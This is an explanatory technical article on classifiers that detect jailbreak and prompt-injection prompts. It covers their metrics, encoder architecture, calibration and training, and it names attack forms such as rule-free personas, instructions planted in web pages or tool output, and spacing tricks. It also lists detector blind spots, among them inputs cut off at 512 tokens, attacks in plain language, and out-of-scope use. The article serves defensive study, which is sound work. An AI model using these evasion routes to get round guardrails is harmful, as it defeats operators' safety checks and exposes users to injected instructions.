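# Detecting jailbreak prompts with ModernBERT-style classifiers: how they work and where they fail

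## What is a jailbreak classifier, and what is it meant to catch?

A jailbreak classifier is a small text model that reads a prompt before a large language model does and scores how likely the prompt is to be an attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has none. The classifier is one kind of guardrail, a check outside the main model that can block, flag or reroute its inputs or outputs. Many developers now build these classifiers on ModernBERT, an encoder released in December 2024. An encoder is a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) that reads the whole text in both directions and outputs a numerical representation of it rather than new text. However, much of the published evidence is about older, related encoders such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, and a good deal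 of it comes from the companies that make the classifiers.

### One prompt and two possible errors

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot. The application sends the text to the classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The operator has chosen a threshold, say 0.5, and the application treats any prompt that scores at or above it as an attack. The application passes lower-scoring prompts unchanged to the main model and, in the simplest arrangement, blocks the rest. The model card for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a DeBERTa-based classifier, gives sample scores of about 0.00001 for a request for a poem and 0.99994 for a prompt that opens by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

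According to *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for these detectors, such a gateway receives a single string of text, keeps no memory of earlier requests and gets no information about the main model's answer.

A jailbreak classifier can fail in two ways. If an attack scores below the threshold, the application forwards it, and the main model's own safety training may be the only defence left. If a harmless prompt scores above the threshold, the application blocks it and the user gets no answer. Shire and Kim argue that this second error is worse than a mistaken refusal by the main model, because rephrasing or further reasoning can sometimes overturn a refusal, while a blocked prompt never reaches the model. This slightly overstates the difference, since a blocked user can rephrase too, but a block does prevent any further examination of the context.

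### The metrics, from one table

Take an invented classifier and test it on 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, with the threshold fixed in advance.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 100 harmless prompts | 5 | 95 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 5 of 100, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. Here the classifier flagged 95 prompts and 90 of them were attacks, so precision is 94.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

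$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.947 \times 0.90}{0.947 + 0.90} \approx 0.923$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either one is low. A detector that flagged three of the attacks and nothing else would have perfect precision and an F1 of about 0.06. Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, and an even split gives higher scores than most real traffic would. Meta cites this dependence as its reason for reporting recall, FPR and AUC for its first Prompt Guard.

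AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR, and it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The table records only which side of the threshold each prompt fell on, so it gives a range for the AUC but not its exact value. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, 90 × 95 = 8,550 contain a flagged attack and a harmless prompt that passed, so the attack scored higher. Another 10 × 5 = 50 contain a missed attack and a flagged harmless prompt, so the harmless prompt scored higher. In the other 1,400, both prompts fell on the same side of the threshold and either could have scored higher, so the AUC is between 0.855 and 0.995.

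That wide range hints at why a high AUC can mislead. Operators who can tolerate very few false alarms care more about recall at a fixed FPR, which is the share of attacks that score above a threshold set so that only, say, 1% of harmless prompts do. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card lists results from a private English test that Meta built and ran itself. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and its successor 0.998, but recall at 1% FPR was 21.2% for the old model and 97.5% for the new one. (*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanied the release, prints the newer model's AUC as .98, probably a dropped digit.) A gap of 0.011 in AUC thus went with a gap of 76 percentage points in recall. A few harmless prompts with very high scores can cause this, because they push the threshold above most of the attacks but appear in too few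 of the pairs of attacks and harmless prompts to change AUC much.

### Three targets under one name

All of these numbers depend on what the testers counted as an attack, and products and papers routinely mix three different things.

A jailbreak tries to get the main model to break its safety rules. In a mild case, a user asks the model to answer as a fictional character who has no rules, then asks for something it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is text that tries to replace the instructions of an application's developer or user, often from within a document or tool output that the user didn't write. Meta gives the example of a line on a web page telling the assistant to recommend one product over all others. This is a problem because the instruction comes from a third party, even though product recommendations are allowed. A harmful request asks directly for forbidden content,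 such as how to make a weapon.

Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, as the security vendor Pillar Security points out in *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead distinguishes four families, separating jailbreaks from prompt injections and adding extraction attacks, which try to draw out hidden system information. It counts role-play as a jailbreak technique, whereas in Shire and Kim's benchmark role-play attacks make up 15% of the "injections".

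It is cleaner to judge a prompt's content and wording separately. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model that does this for every input. The table shows the four combinations and the number of standalone prompts of each kind in the model's synthetic training data.

| | No trick in the wording | Trick in the wording |
|---|---|---|
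| Harmless content | A greeting (74,706) | An order to disregard the text above and say hello (7,594) |
| Harmful content | A plain question about making a weapon (40,244) | The same question, put to a persona without rules (45,071) |

Prompts in the top right cell use a trick but contain nothing harmful for a content filter to find. Those in the bottom left are harmful but contain no trick, so a filter for tricks would have nothing to detect. Either filter could flag the prompts in the bottom right, which are both harmful and tricky, so those prompts don't help tell the two filters apart. About 86% of the tricky prompts in this data are also harmful in content, so a test set with similar proportions could make a content filter look like a decent jailbreak detector.

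Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier meant to flag a prompt only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful", according to Meta's documentation. It should therefore let a plain question about weapons through. The first Prompt Guard also had a separate "injection" label for out-of-place instructions in third-party text. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that Meta dropped the label because this broader target produced too many false positives when the classifier had no information about what the user or the application was trying to do. Toxicity classifiers can miss jailbreaks because they work on overtly harmful text, which jailbreaks often don't contain, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes.

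A classifier used outside its intended scope can miss nearly every attack. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports tests on prompt injections against web agents, which are language models that browse pages on a user's behalf. Prompt Guard 2 (the 86-million-parameter version) caught 2.06% of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, caught 4.02%. The first Prompt Guard caught 33.12%, but its precision was only 48.12%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 48% of the test cases were attacks, so the classifier must have flagged roughly a third of both attacks and harmless cases, which means its flags gave almost no information about which cases were attacks. The paper proposes a competing guard, which looks better against weak baselines, but the results are consistent with what Meta says about the scope of its own model.

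Shire and Kim found a similar but less extreme result. On their main test set, Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 36.9% at the default threshold of 0.5, while Llama Guard 3-1B, a small text-only relative of the vision model, had a recall of 42.0%. They class both as "broad-safety" models, which fits Llama Guard but not Prompt Guard 2, whose scope Meta had deliberately narrowed. Only 29% of the injections in their collection are explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions, which may account for much of what Prompt Guard 2 missed.

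Even a precise definition of what the classifier should catch doesn't settle how to label some prompts. Meta acknowledges that the same text can be benign in one application and malicious in another. For example, a request to take on a new persona is normal on a story-writing site but suspicious in a bank's customer service chat. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish these cases unless someone has fine-tuned it on prompts from the application where it is used.

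### Other detectors, and the case for a small one

Encoders are one of several defenses against jailbreaks. The simplest is a keyword filter, a hand-written list of phrases and patterns. In Shire and Kim's tests, such a list raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts but caught only 3.5% of injections. Perplexity filters, which the survey *SoK* (2025) groups with classifiers as "model-based" guardrails, flag text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Generative guards, such as Llama Guard and AprielGuard, are text-generating language models fine-tuned to write a safety verdict, and they usually have a billion parameters or more. A probe is a simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Fomin fits a logistic regression to the activations at the last token (word fragment) of the user's message.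 This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Developers also train the main model itself to refuse, but jailbreaks are designed to defeat that training.

Operators have practical reasons for wanting a small separate model. The first is speed. On an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip with a 512-token input, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per classification for the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 and 19.3 milliseconds for a 22-million-parameter version. Cost is another reason, since the first Prompt Guard is small enough to run, or even fine-tune, without a graphics processor. An operator can also host such a model on its own machines and check prompts without sending them to another company. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) argues for local checking on grounds of both privacy and delay. A separate guard also filters prompts without modifying the main model,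 as *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out. When a new attack appears, the operator can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, so earlier testing of the main model still applies.

Meta also argues that layering helps, because an attacker has to get the same prompt past both the classifier and the main model. Meta says the elaborate prompts that defeat safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to detect. This is plausible, since ordinary users rarely write anything like a page-long script for a persona without rules. However, the model card reports no separate measurement of this, and the argument applies much better to jailbreaks than to an inconspicuous sentence buried in a web page. A narrow classifier also has the disadvantage that an operator who wants to catch harmful requests as well needs a second check. *AprielGuard*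 argues for a single larger model because running separate ones adds delay and complexity.

### What a flag does not show

A flag means that a prompt scored above the threshold, not that the attack would have worked. The classifier runs before the main model answers, and success depends on that answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) defines success fairly strictly. The model must neither refuse nor avoid the harmful content, and its output must be relevant to what the attacker wanted and give detailed, accurate guidance. Many attempts fail to meet this standard because the disguise distorts the request, so the model answers a different question or makes things up. Success can also vary between attempts. Kumari notes in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks, that model outputs vary and a prompt that fails once may get a different result when somebody modifies or repeats it.

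Shire and Kim count an attack as successful when the detector lets it through, but they note that this does not mean the main model will carry it out.

Many of the attacks a classifier flags can be ones that would fail even without it, as Meta's own tests show. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool outputs. The attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no guardrail and 7.5% of the time with Prompt Guard 2. Even a classifier that flagged every attack would have prevented a breach in only 17.6% of cases, because the other attacks failed without a guardrail.

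## How does a ModernBERT-style model turn a prompt into a score?

Meta's sample scores of 0.00001 and 0.99994 come from a fixed series of calculations that is nearly the same in every encoder-based classifier. The classifier splits the text into pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, mixes those lists over many layers, condenses them into one list, and reduces that list to a single number for each label.

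### From text to vectors

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *PangolinGuard* (Carpintero, 2025), a walkthrough of building a prompt classifier on ModernBERT, uses the example "When was chocolate first discovered?" The five words and the question mark become six tokens, and the tokenizer adds a special classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, which makes eight numbers in total. "Chocolate" becomes 14354. ModernBERT's vocabulary has 50,368 entries, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into smaller pieces.

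Each token's number is the index of a row in an embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of ModernBERT, and training has set those numbers to capture some of the token's meaning. The vector doesn't yet depend on context, so the word "act" has the same vector in a request to act as a lawless character as in a question about an act of Parliament.

### Attention in both directions

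The layers add the context. In each one, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. With the queries, keys and values of the whole prompt stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

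where $d$ is the length of a query. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, $QK^{\top}$ is an $n \times n$ table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Softmax converts each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's update is the weighted average of the values. ModernBERT-base does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, passes the results through a small feed-forward network and repeats the process over 22 layers.

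In an encoder, each token's vector can depend on the tokens before and after it. If a prompt opens with a long piece of fiction and ends with a forbidden request, the vectors for the opening words can reflect that request. They can't in an ordinary text-generating model, where each vector depends only on the token itself and earlier ones.

### Pooling, logits and the threshold

The last layer outputs one vector for each token, but the classifier needs one for the whole prompt. It usually uses the classification token's vector, which contains information from the other tokens, but it can instead average all the vectors. Carpintero uses the classification token for PangolinGuard but suggests averaging for long inputs, because in most of ModernBERT's layers that token receives information only from nearby text.

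A classification head then processes the pooled vector. In the base version of PangolinGuard, the head applies one more 768-by-768 matrix, a nonlinear function and a normalisation step, then a linear layer with two outputs. If $h$ is the vector that reaches this last layer, the outputs are $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned. These outputs, called logits, can take any value, so softmax converts them into two positive numbers that add up to 1.

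Suppose the logits are −1.2 for "benign" and 2.1 for "attack". The attack probability is

$$p=\frac{e^{2.1}}{e^{-1.2}+e^{2.1}}=\frac{8.17}{0.30+8.17}\approx 0.96$$

With two labels, the score depends only on the difference between the logits. Here the difference is 3.3, so logits of 10 and 13.3 would give the same score of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the prompt gets whichever label has the larger logit.

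Developers don't have to use 0.5 as the threshold. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, a 2026 jailbreak classifier unrelated to Meta's models despite its name, comes with a logit-difference threshold of −1.34, or a probability of about 0.207. An application using this threshold can flag prompts even when "benign" has the higher logit. NeuralTrust warns that a threshold of 0.5 will not reproduce its reported results.

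The score that common software reports is easy to misread because it is the probability of the winning label, which may be "safe". For a question about Angela Merkel's climate policies, PangolinGuard returns the label "safe" with a score of 0.9987, so the attack probability is 0.0013. An operator who compared 0.9987 with an attack threshold would block a harmless question.

### What ModernBERT changed

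All of this also applies to BERT, the encoder Google released in 2018. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, keeping BERT's overall design but changing what happens inside the layers and how the hardware runs them. Their announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), describes it as a slot-in replacement for BERT-like models. The base size has 149 million parameters and 22 layers, and the large size has 395 million parameters, 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The team trained both on 2 trillion tokens of English text and code by hiding some of the tokens and having the model predict them.

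One change concerns word order. The attention formula takes no account of where a token stands, so BERT adds a learned position vector to each embedding. It has 512 of these, and a 513th token would have none. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then the dot product of a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

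$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k)=q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

The result depends only on the distance $n-m$, so two words ten tokens apart have the same positional relationship at the start of a prompt as at the end. The model also doesn't need a table of positions, which could run out of entries.

ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, sixteen times BERT's limit. Its training used sequences of up to 1,024 tokens for the first 1.7 trillion tokens and up to 8,192 for the rest.

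Full attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. At 8,192 tokens, a layer with full attention compares 8,192 × 8,192 pairs, or about 67 million. ModernBERT uses full ("global") attention only in every third layer. The other layers use local attention, which compares each token only with those in a 128-token window around it. That comes to 8,192 × 128 pairs, or about 1 million, which is 64 times fewer. The whole model makes only roughly three times fewer comparisons, because the global layers still compare every pair. Local attention saves nothing on a 60-token prompt, because the window around each token already covers the whole prompt.

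In trials of up to 100 billion training tokens, Warner and colleagues found that the alternating design performed identically on later tasks to a model with full attention in every layer. Local attention could in principle lose information that depends on distant parts of a text. In a 2026 talk, *AI Guardrails*, Carpintero argues that the mixture suits attack detection because local layers can pick up a suspicious string of characters while global layers connect evidence scattered through a document. This is reasonable, but he doesn't test it separately.

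The last major change removes padding. Graphics processors handle prompts in batches, and the prompts in a batch normally have to be the same length, so software fills out the shorter ones with empty tokens, which the model then processes unnecessarily. ModernBERT removes the empty tokens and joins the real ones into one sequence, with a mask that prevents tokens in one prompt from using information from another.

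The team's own speed tests on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card show the effect of removing padding. When every text had exactly 512 tokens, BERT-base was faster, at 180,400 tokens per second against 148,100 for ModernBERT-base. When lengths varied around an average of 256, BERT's useful speed fell to 90,200 while ModernBERT's stayed at 147,300. A service that checks one prompt at a time has no padding to remove, so it wouldn't get this gain.

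### Why one pass is enough

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. A two-label classifier needs only one forward pass because its head has a separate output for each label.

A generative guard produces its answer as text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the guard receives the prompt with instructions and generates a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a category if the answer is "unsafe". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so it requires another pass through the model, although software can reuse much of the earlier computation. A guard that generates its reasoning before the answer may need hundreds of passes.

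A generative guard can also give just a verdict in one pass. Liu and colleagues take the logits for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens where the guard would write its verdict, and apply softmax to those two alone. The guard then works as a two-label classifier, and it still needs more compute than an encoder mainly because it is larger. But a generative guard can often take a new policy in its instructions, while an encoder needs retraining before it can use a new label.

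### DeBERTa, Ettin and mmBERT

Developers can attach the same kind of head to other encoders. Many earlier prompt classifiers use DeBERTaV3, and two newer families follow ModernBERT's design.

| Base model | Parameters | Longest input, in tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base | 183 million | 512 | English |
| ModernBERT, two sizes | 149 and 395 million | 8,192 | English |
| Ettin, six sizes | 17 million to 1 billion | About 8,000 | Mainly English |
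| mmBERT, two sizes | 140 and 307 million | 8,192 | 1,833 |

DeBERTa, the model family behind Meta's first Prompt Guard, keeps each token's content and position in separate vectors and calculates attention from both. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) then changed the training task. A smaller model replaces some tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the main model predicts whether each token is the original. The main model therefore learns from every token, whereas predicting hidden tokens gives feedback only on the hidden ones (15% of the text in the standard BERT recipe).

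The two models share an embedding table, but the helper's training moves similar words closer together while the main model's training moves them apart. He et al. fixed this conflict by blocking the main model's updates to the shared table and giving the main model a separate table of corrections. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.8% with the new task and to 89.3% with the fix added.

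It isn't clear that ModernBERT is a better starting point than DeBERTaV3. On GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks, Warner and colleagues report that ModernBERT scored 88.4 against DeBERTaV3's 88.1 for the base models, but 90.4 against 91.4 for the large ones. These models had learned from different data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) removed that difference in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* by training a French ModernBERT on the same text as an existing French DeBERTaV3. The DeBERTaV3 model had the higher average on all five tasks, even though it had gone through the data once and ModernBERT about three times. The margins were modest, at 84.8% against 83.3% on the French version of the sentence test and 95.6% against 95.2% on classifying product reviews.

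ModernBERT's advantage in that comparison was speed. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 1,300 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, while training DeBERTaV3 on 275 billion took about 2,700. Antoun and colleagues attribute a significant part of this difference to software optimisations not yet available for DeBERTa. They also found ModernBERT harder to fine-tune, and several runs on a question-answering task failed to converge. None of these tasks involved jailbreaks, but the results give little reason to expect a ModernBERT classifier to be more accurate on short prompts just because its base model is newer. The stronger reasons to use it are its speed, memory use and longer input.

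Warner and colleagues did not release ModernBERT's training data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) reproduced the recipe with public data and called the result Ettin. Among other changes, they hid 15% of the tokens instead of 30% in the final phase of training. Ettin's 150-million-parameter encoder scores 88.9 on GLUE, slightly above ModernBERT-base. The 68-million-parameter encoder scores 87.2 and could be useful to operators without a graphics processor.

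Each Ettin encoder has a twin decoder, a text-generating model with the same shape and training data, so Weller and colleagues could test whether converting a decoder into an encoder is worthwhile. They gave a 1-billion-parameter decoder two-way attention and trained it to predict hidden words in another 50 billion tokens of text. The 400-million-parameter encoder still beat it on MNLI, a classification benchmark. At these sizes, a model trained in both directions from the start has an advantage on classification. The experiment didn't include decoders with 8 billion parameters or more, the size of many generative guards.

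For prompts in other languages, there is *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which combines ModernBERT's architecture with the larger vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2. Its training covered 3 trillion tokens, starting with 60 languages, expanding to 110, and adding the remaining 1,700 or so only in the last 100 billion. Most of these last languages have little text, so adding them late avoids repeating the same documents many times.

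The large vocabulary accounts for most of mmBERT's size. Of the base model's 307 million parameters, 197 million are in the embedding table, and the layers have the same 110 million as ModernBERT-base. mmBERT-base does slightly worse in English, scoring 86.3 on GLUE compared with 87.4 for ModernBERT-base in the same team's tests. NeuralTrust built its classifier on the small version of mmBERT and trained it on nine languages. The company notes that the classifier will process other languages, but that nobody has established how well.

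### Why 0.96 may not mean 96%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often prompts are attacks. For example, about 96% of the prompts that a calibrated classifier gives an attack probability of 0.96 are attacks. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to 1, so the scores may not be calibrated.

Training tends to make the scores too extreme. The standard loss for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. Raising $p$ from 0.96 to 0.999 still lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the logits apart on examples that the model already classifies correctly. PangolinGuard's base version gives a score of 0.999989 to a role-play request about making an illegal substance, which literally means odds of about 89,000 to 1. The same model classified 78.5% of prompts correctly on Carpintero's mixture of outside benchmarks.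 That figure covers all prompts, not just the most confident verdicts, but it is a good reason to doubt such odds.

Liu and colleagues measured calibration in nine generative guards, using the expected calibration error. This sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

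$B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. If a guard's confidence averages 98% across 100 prompts in one bin and it is correct on 90 of them, that bin has a gap of 8 percentage points. The best guard for classifying prompts, WildGuard, had an average calibration error of 14.4%, and Liu and colleagues note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. Most of WildGuard's verdicts had a confidence above 90%.

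On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's calibration error rose to 34.9% even though its F1 was 92.8%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so most of the error must have come from correct verdicts with low confidence. We therefore can't assume that scores are always too high, and a correction that suits ordinary prompts could make scores on jailbreaks worse. These results are for generative guards, but encoder classifiers use the same softmax and usually the same loss.

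The most common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. Dividing by 2 reduces the difference of 3.3 to 1.65 and the score from 0.96 to 0.84. In a two-label classifier, this doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so AUC and recall at a fixed FPR stay the same. An operator who only blocks prompts above a tested threshold therefore doesn't need calibrated scores. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example to send prompts that are 80% likely to be attacks to a human reviewer.

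A classifier's score is well calibrated only for a particular mix of attacks and harmless prompts. Suppose a score of 0.96 means a 96% chance of an attack on a test set where half the prompts are attacks, and the operator then moves the classifier to a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. If the attacks and harmless prompts are otherwise similar to those in the test set, the odds that a prompt scoring 0.96 is an attack fall by a factor of about 1,000, from 24 to 1 to roughly 0.024 to 1, which is a probability of only about 2.3%.

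### Why a long window may not help

The base ModernBERT model can process up to 8,192 tokens, but a classifier built on it may handle far fewer. NeuralTrust's model inherits a long window from mmBERT, but the company fine-tuned it on inputs of at most 512 tokens and tells users to cut prompts to that length. Text after the cut has no effect on the score, so if a user pastes in a 3,000-token document with an attack in the final paragraph, the classifier can return "benign" with high confidence.

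Raising the limit in the software would let the classifier read the whole document, but fine-tuning on 256 or 512 tokens doesn't train it to find one bad sentence among thousands of harmless ones. Pooling makes this harder because a 40-token attack supplies only 0.5% of the vectors in an average over 8,000 tokens, although attention will have spread some of the attack's influence to the other vectors.

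Warner and colleagues found a comparable problem in document search. Without fine-tuning on long documents, ModernBERT-base scored 27.4 on a long-document test, while GTE-en-MLM, an encoder with the same context window, scored 34.3. After both were fine-tuned on long documents, they scored 44.0 and 44.4. Search is a different task from detecting attacks, but the result suggests that developers who want to classify long inputs need to include long examples in the fine-tuning data, with attacks at different positions. Otherwise, the operator has to split the text into pieces of the length used in training.

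## How are these classifiers trained?

A developer starts with an encoder that has already learned general English, adds a classification head with random parameters, and runs thousands of labelled prompts through the combined model. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to move the scores towards the labels. Developers call this fine-tuning, and it costs very little. In his talk, Carpintero promises a working ModernBERT classifier for under a dollar. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the prompts and their labels.

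### The PangolinGuard recipe

Carpintero trained PangolinGuard on the dataset from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which was assembled for a DeBERTaV3 classifier of the same name. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets of ordinary instructions and known attacks, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 435 more attacks in formats that the public data mostly lacked, such as emails, log files and CSV tables. The resulting dataset contains 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks.

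About 80% of the prompts are therefore harmless, so a classifier that labels everything harmless would have an accuracy of 80%. *PangolinGuard* also tracks macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. That classifier would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

Carpintero randomly split the prompts into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). His other settings are close to standard practice.

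| Setting | PangolinGuard |
|---|---|
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens |
| Loss | Cross-entropy |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, decreasing linearly |
| Batch size | 64 prompts |
| Length of training | 2 epochs, or about 1,920 steps |
| Choice of checkpoint | Highest macro F1 on the 20% test set |

An epoch is one pass through the training prompts, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is small because large adjustments could destroy what the encoder learned before fine-tuning. The input limit is a maximum, so the data may still contain few long attacks. Li and Liu cut the same prompts to 512 tokens for their own model.

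The loss measures how wrong a score is. If $p$ is the attack probability and $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt, the cross-entropy loss for one prompt is

$$L=-\bigl[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the classifier correctly gives an attack a score of 0.96. The loss is $-\ln 0.96\approx 0.04$. If it gives a harmless prompt the same score, it is confidently wrong, and the loss is $-\ln 0.04\approx 3.22$, about 79 times as large.

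The software averages the loss over the batch, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that average. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is $p-y$, which is −0.04 for the correct verdict and 0.96 for the mistake, 24 times as large. If a prompt has the wrong label, a correct verdict produces the same large slope and training moves the logits in the wrong direction, so even a few labelling errors can do disproportionate damage.

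Most of the learning happens early in training. In the training log on the *PangolinGuard-Base* model card, F1 is 0.960 after 100 steps, reaches 0.990 by step 800 and peaks at 0.9925 at step 1,800. By the end, the loss was 0.007 on the training prompts and 0.020 on the test set. This gap suggests that the model had begun to memorise individual training prompts, although its test loss hadn't started to rise.

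Carpintero's method for choosing the checkpoint has two small problems. He set training to measure F1 every 100 steps but save the model only every 1,500, so the version with the best F1 may not be the one he kept. He also used the same 20% of prompts to choose the checkpoint and to report the score, which makes the score slightly optimistic. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set would fix the second problem.

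A much larger concern is that the internal test score is a poor guide to accuracy on other prompts. Carpintero reports 99.38% accuracy on the 20% test set, but on his mixture of outside benchmarks the large model scored 84.72% and the base model 78.47%. His timing figures imply that this mixture had only 144 prompts, so the large model got 122 right and the base model 113. The base model was marginally ahead on the internal test set, since the best F1 in the *PangolinGuard-Large* log is 0.9907. A developer who used that test set to choose a model size would have picked the one that did worse on the outside benchmarks, though only by nine prompts.

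### What Meta changed for Prompt Guard 2

Meta's narrower target for Prompt Guard 2 includes orders to override earlier instructions, requests to take on a role without rules, and text that imitates the special formatting of a model's internal prompts, according to Chennabasappa and colleagues. They argue that such attacks suit a small classifier because the wording is explicit and repetitive. This is plausible, but it also means that the classifier has few cues to detect when an attacker uses ordinary language.

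The 86-million-parameter version starts from mDeBERTa-base, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, and the 22-million-parameter version starts from DeBERTa-xsmall. On Meta's private jailbreak test, machine-translated into eight more languages, the larger model had an AUC of 0.995 and the smaller one 0.942. Chennabasappa and colleagues suspect that the smaller model did worse because it lacked multilingual pretraining. On its *Prompt Guard* page, Meta recommends the smaller one mainly to developers who work only in English and have limited hardware.

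Meta's training data included harmless web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions, along with known attacks, synthetic attacks and material from its attempts to break earlier versions of the classifier. Meta doesn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, so outsiders can't reproduce the training as they can with PangolinGuard.

Meta also added a term to the cross-entropy loss, inspired by an earlier method that uses "energy" to detect unfamiliar inputs. For two logits, the energy in that method is

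$$E=-\ln\left(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}\right)$$

Logits of −1.2 and 2.1 give the same attack probability as logits of 10 and 13.3, but the first pair has an energy of about −2.1 and the second about −13.3. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits. The earlier method trains the model to give familiar and unfamiliar inputs different energies.

Chennabasappa and colleagues give no formula for their version of the loss. They say that it penalises "overly confident negative predictions on benign prompts" and so reduces false positives on unfamiliar text. But a confident negative prediction on a benign prompt is normally correct, and it isn't obvious why penalising it would reduce false positives. They credit the new loss with the improvement over the first Prompt Guard, but Meta changed the scope, data and loss together and reports no experiment that varies the loss alone. The narrower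 scope or the extra data could account for more of the jump in recall at 1% FPR than the loss does.

Finally, Meta modified tokenisation to resist extra spaces and broken-up words, which can change the tokens a classifier receives while a person still reads the same message. Meta again did not report the separate effect of this change.

### Five heads on ModernBERT

PangolinGuard and Prompt Guard 2 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, come closer to doing this by putting five classification heads on ModernBERT-large. Their training set had 120,021 prompts, of which 75,250 were safe. They work for Javelin, a company that sells security for language models, and they ran all the tests themselves.

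Sharanga is the baseline. It averages the token vectors and passes the result to a single linear layer.

Mahendra replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It compares the classification token's vector with every other token's vector and uses softmax to turn the results into weights, so a few suspicious words can count for more than the harmless text around them. It also has a deeper head and adds focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets more confident in the right answer. If $p_t$ is the probability given to the correct label, then

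$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\ln p_t$$

Mahendra uses $\gamma=2$. In the earlier example, the confident correct verdict now has a loss of about 0.000065 and the confident mistake about 2.97, so the mistake counts about 45,000 times as much, up from 79 times before. This concentrates training on difficult prompts, but it would also concentrate it on mislabelled ones.

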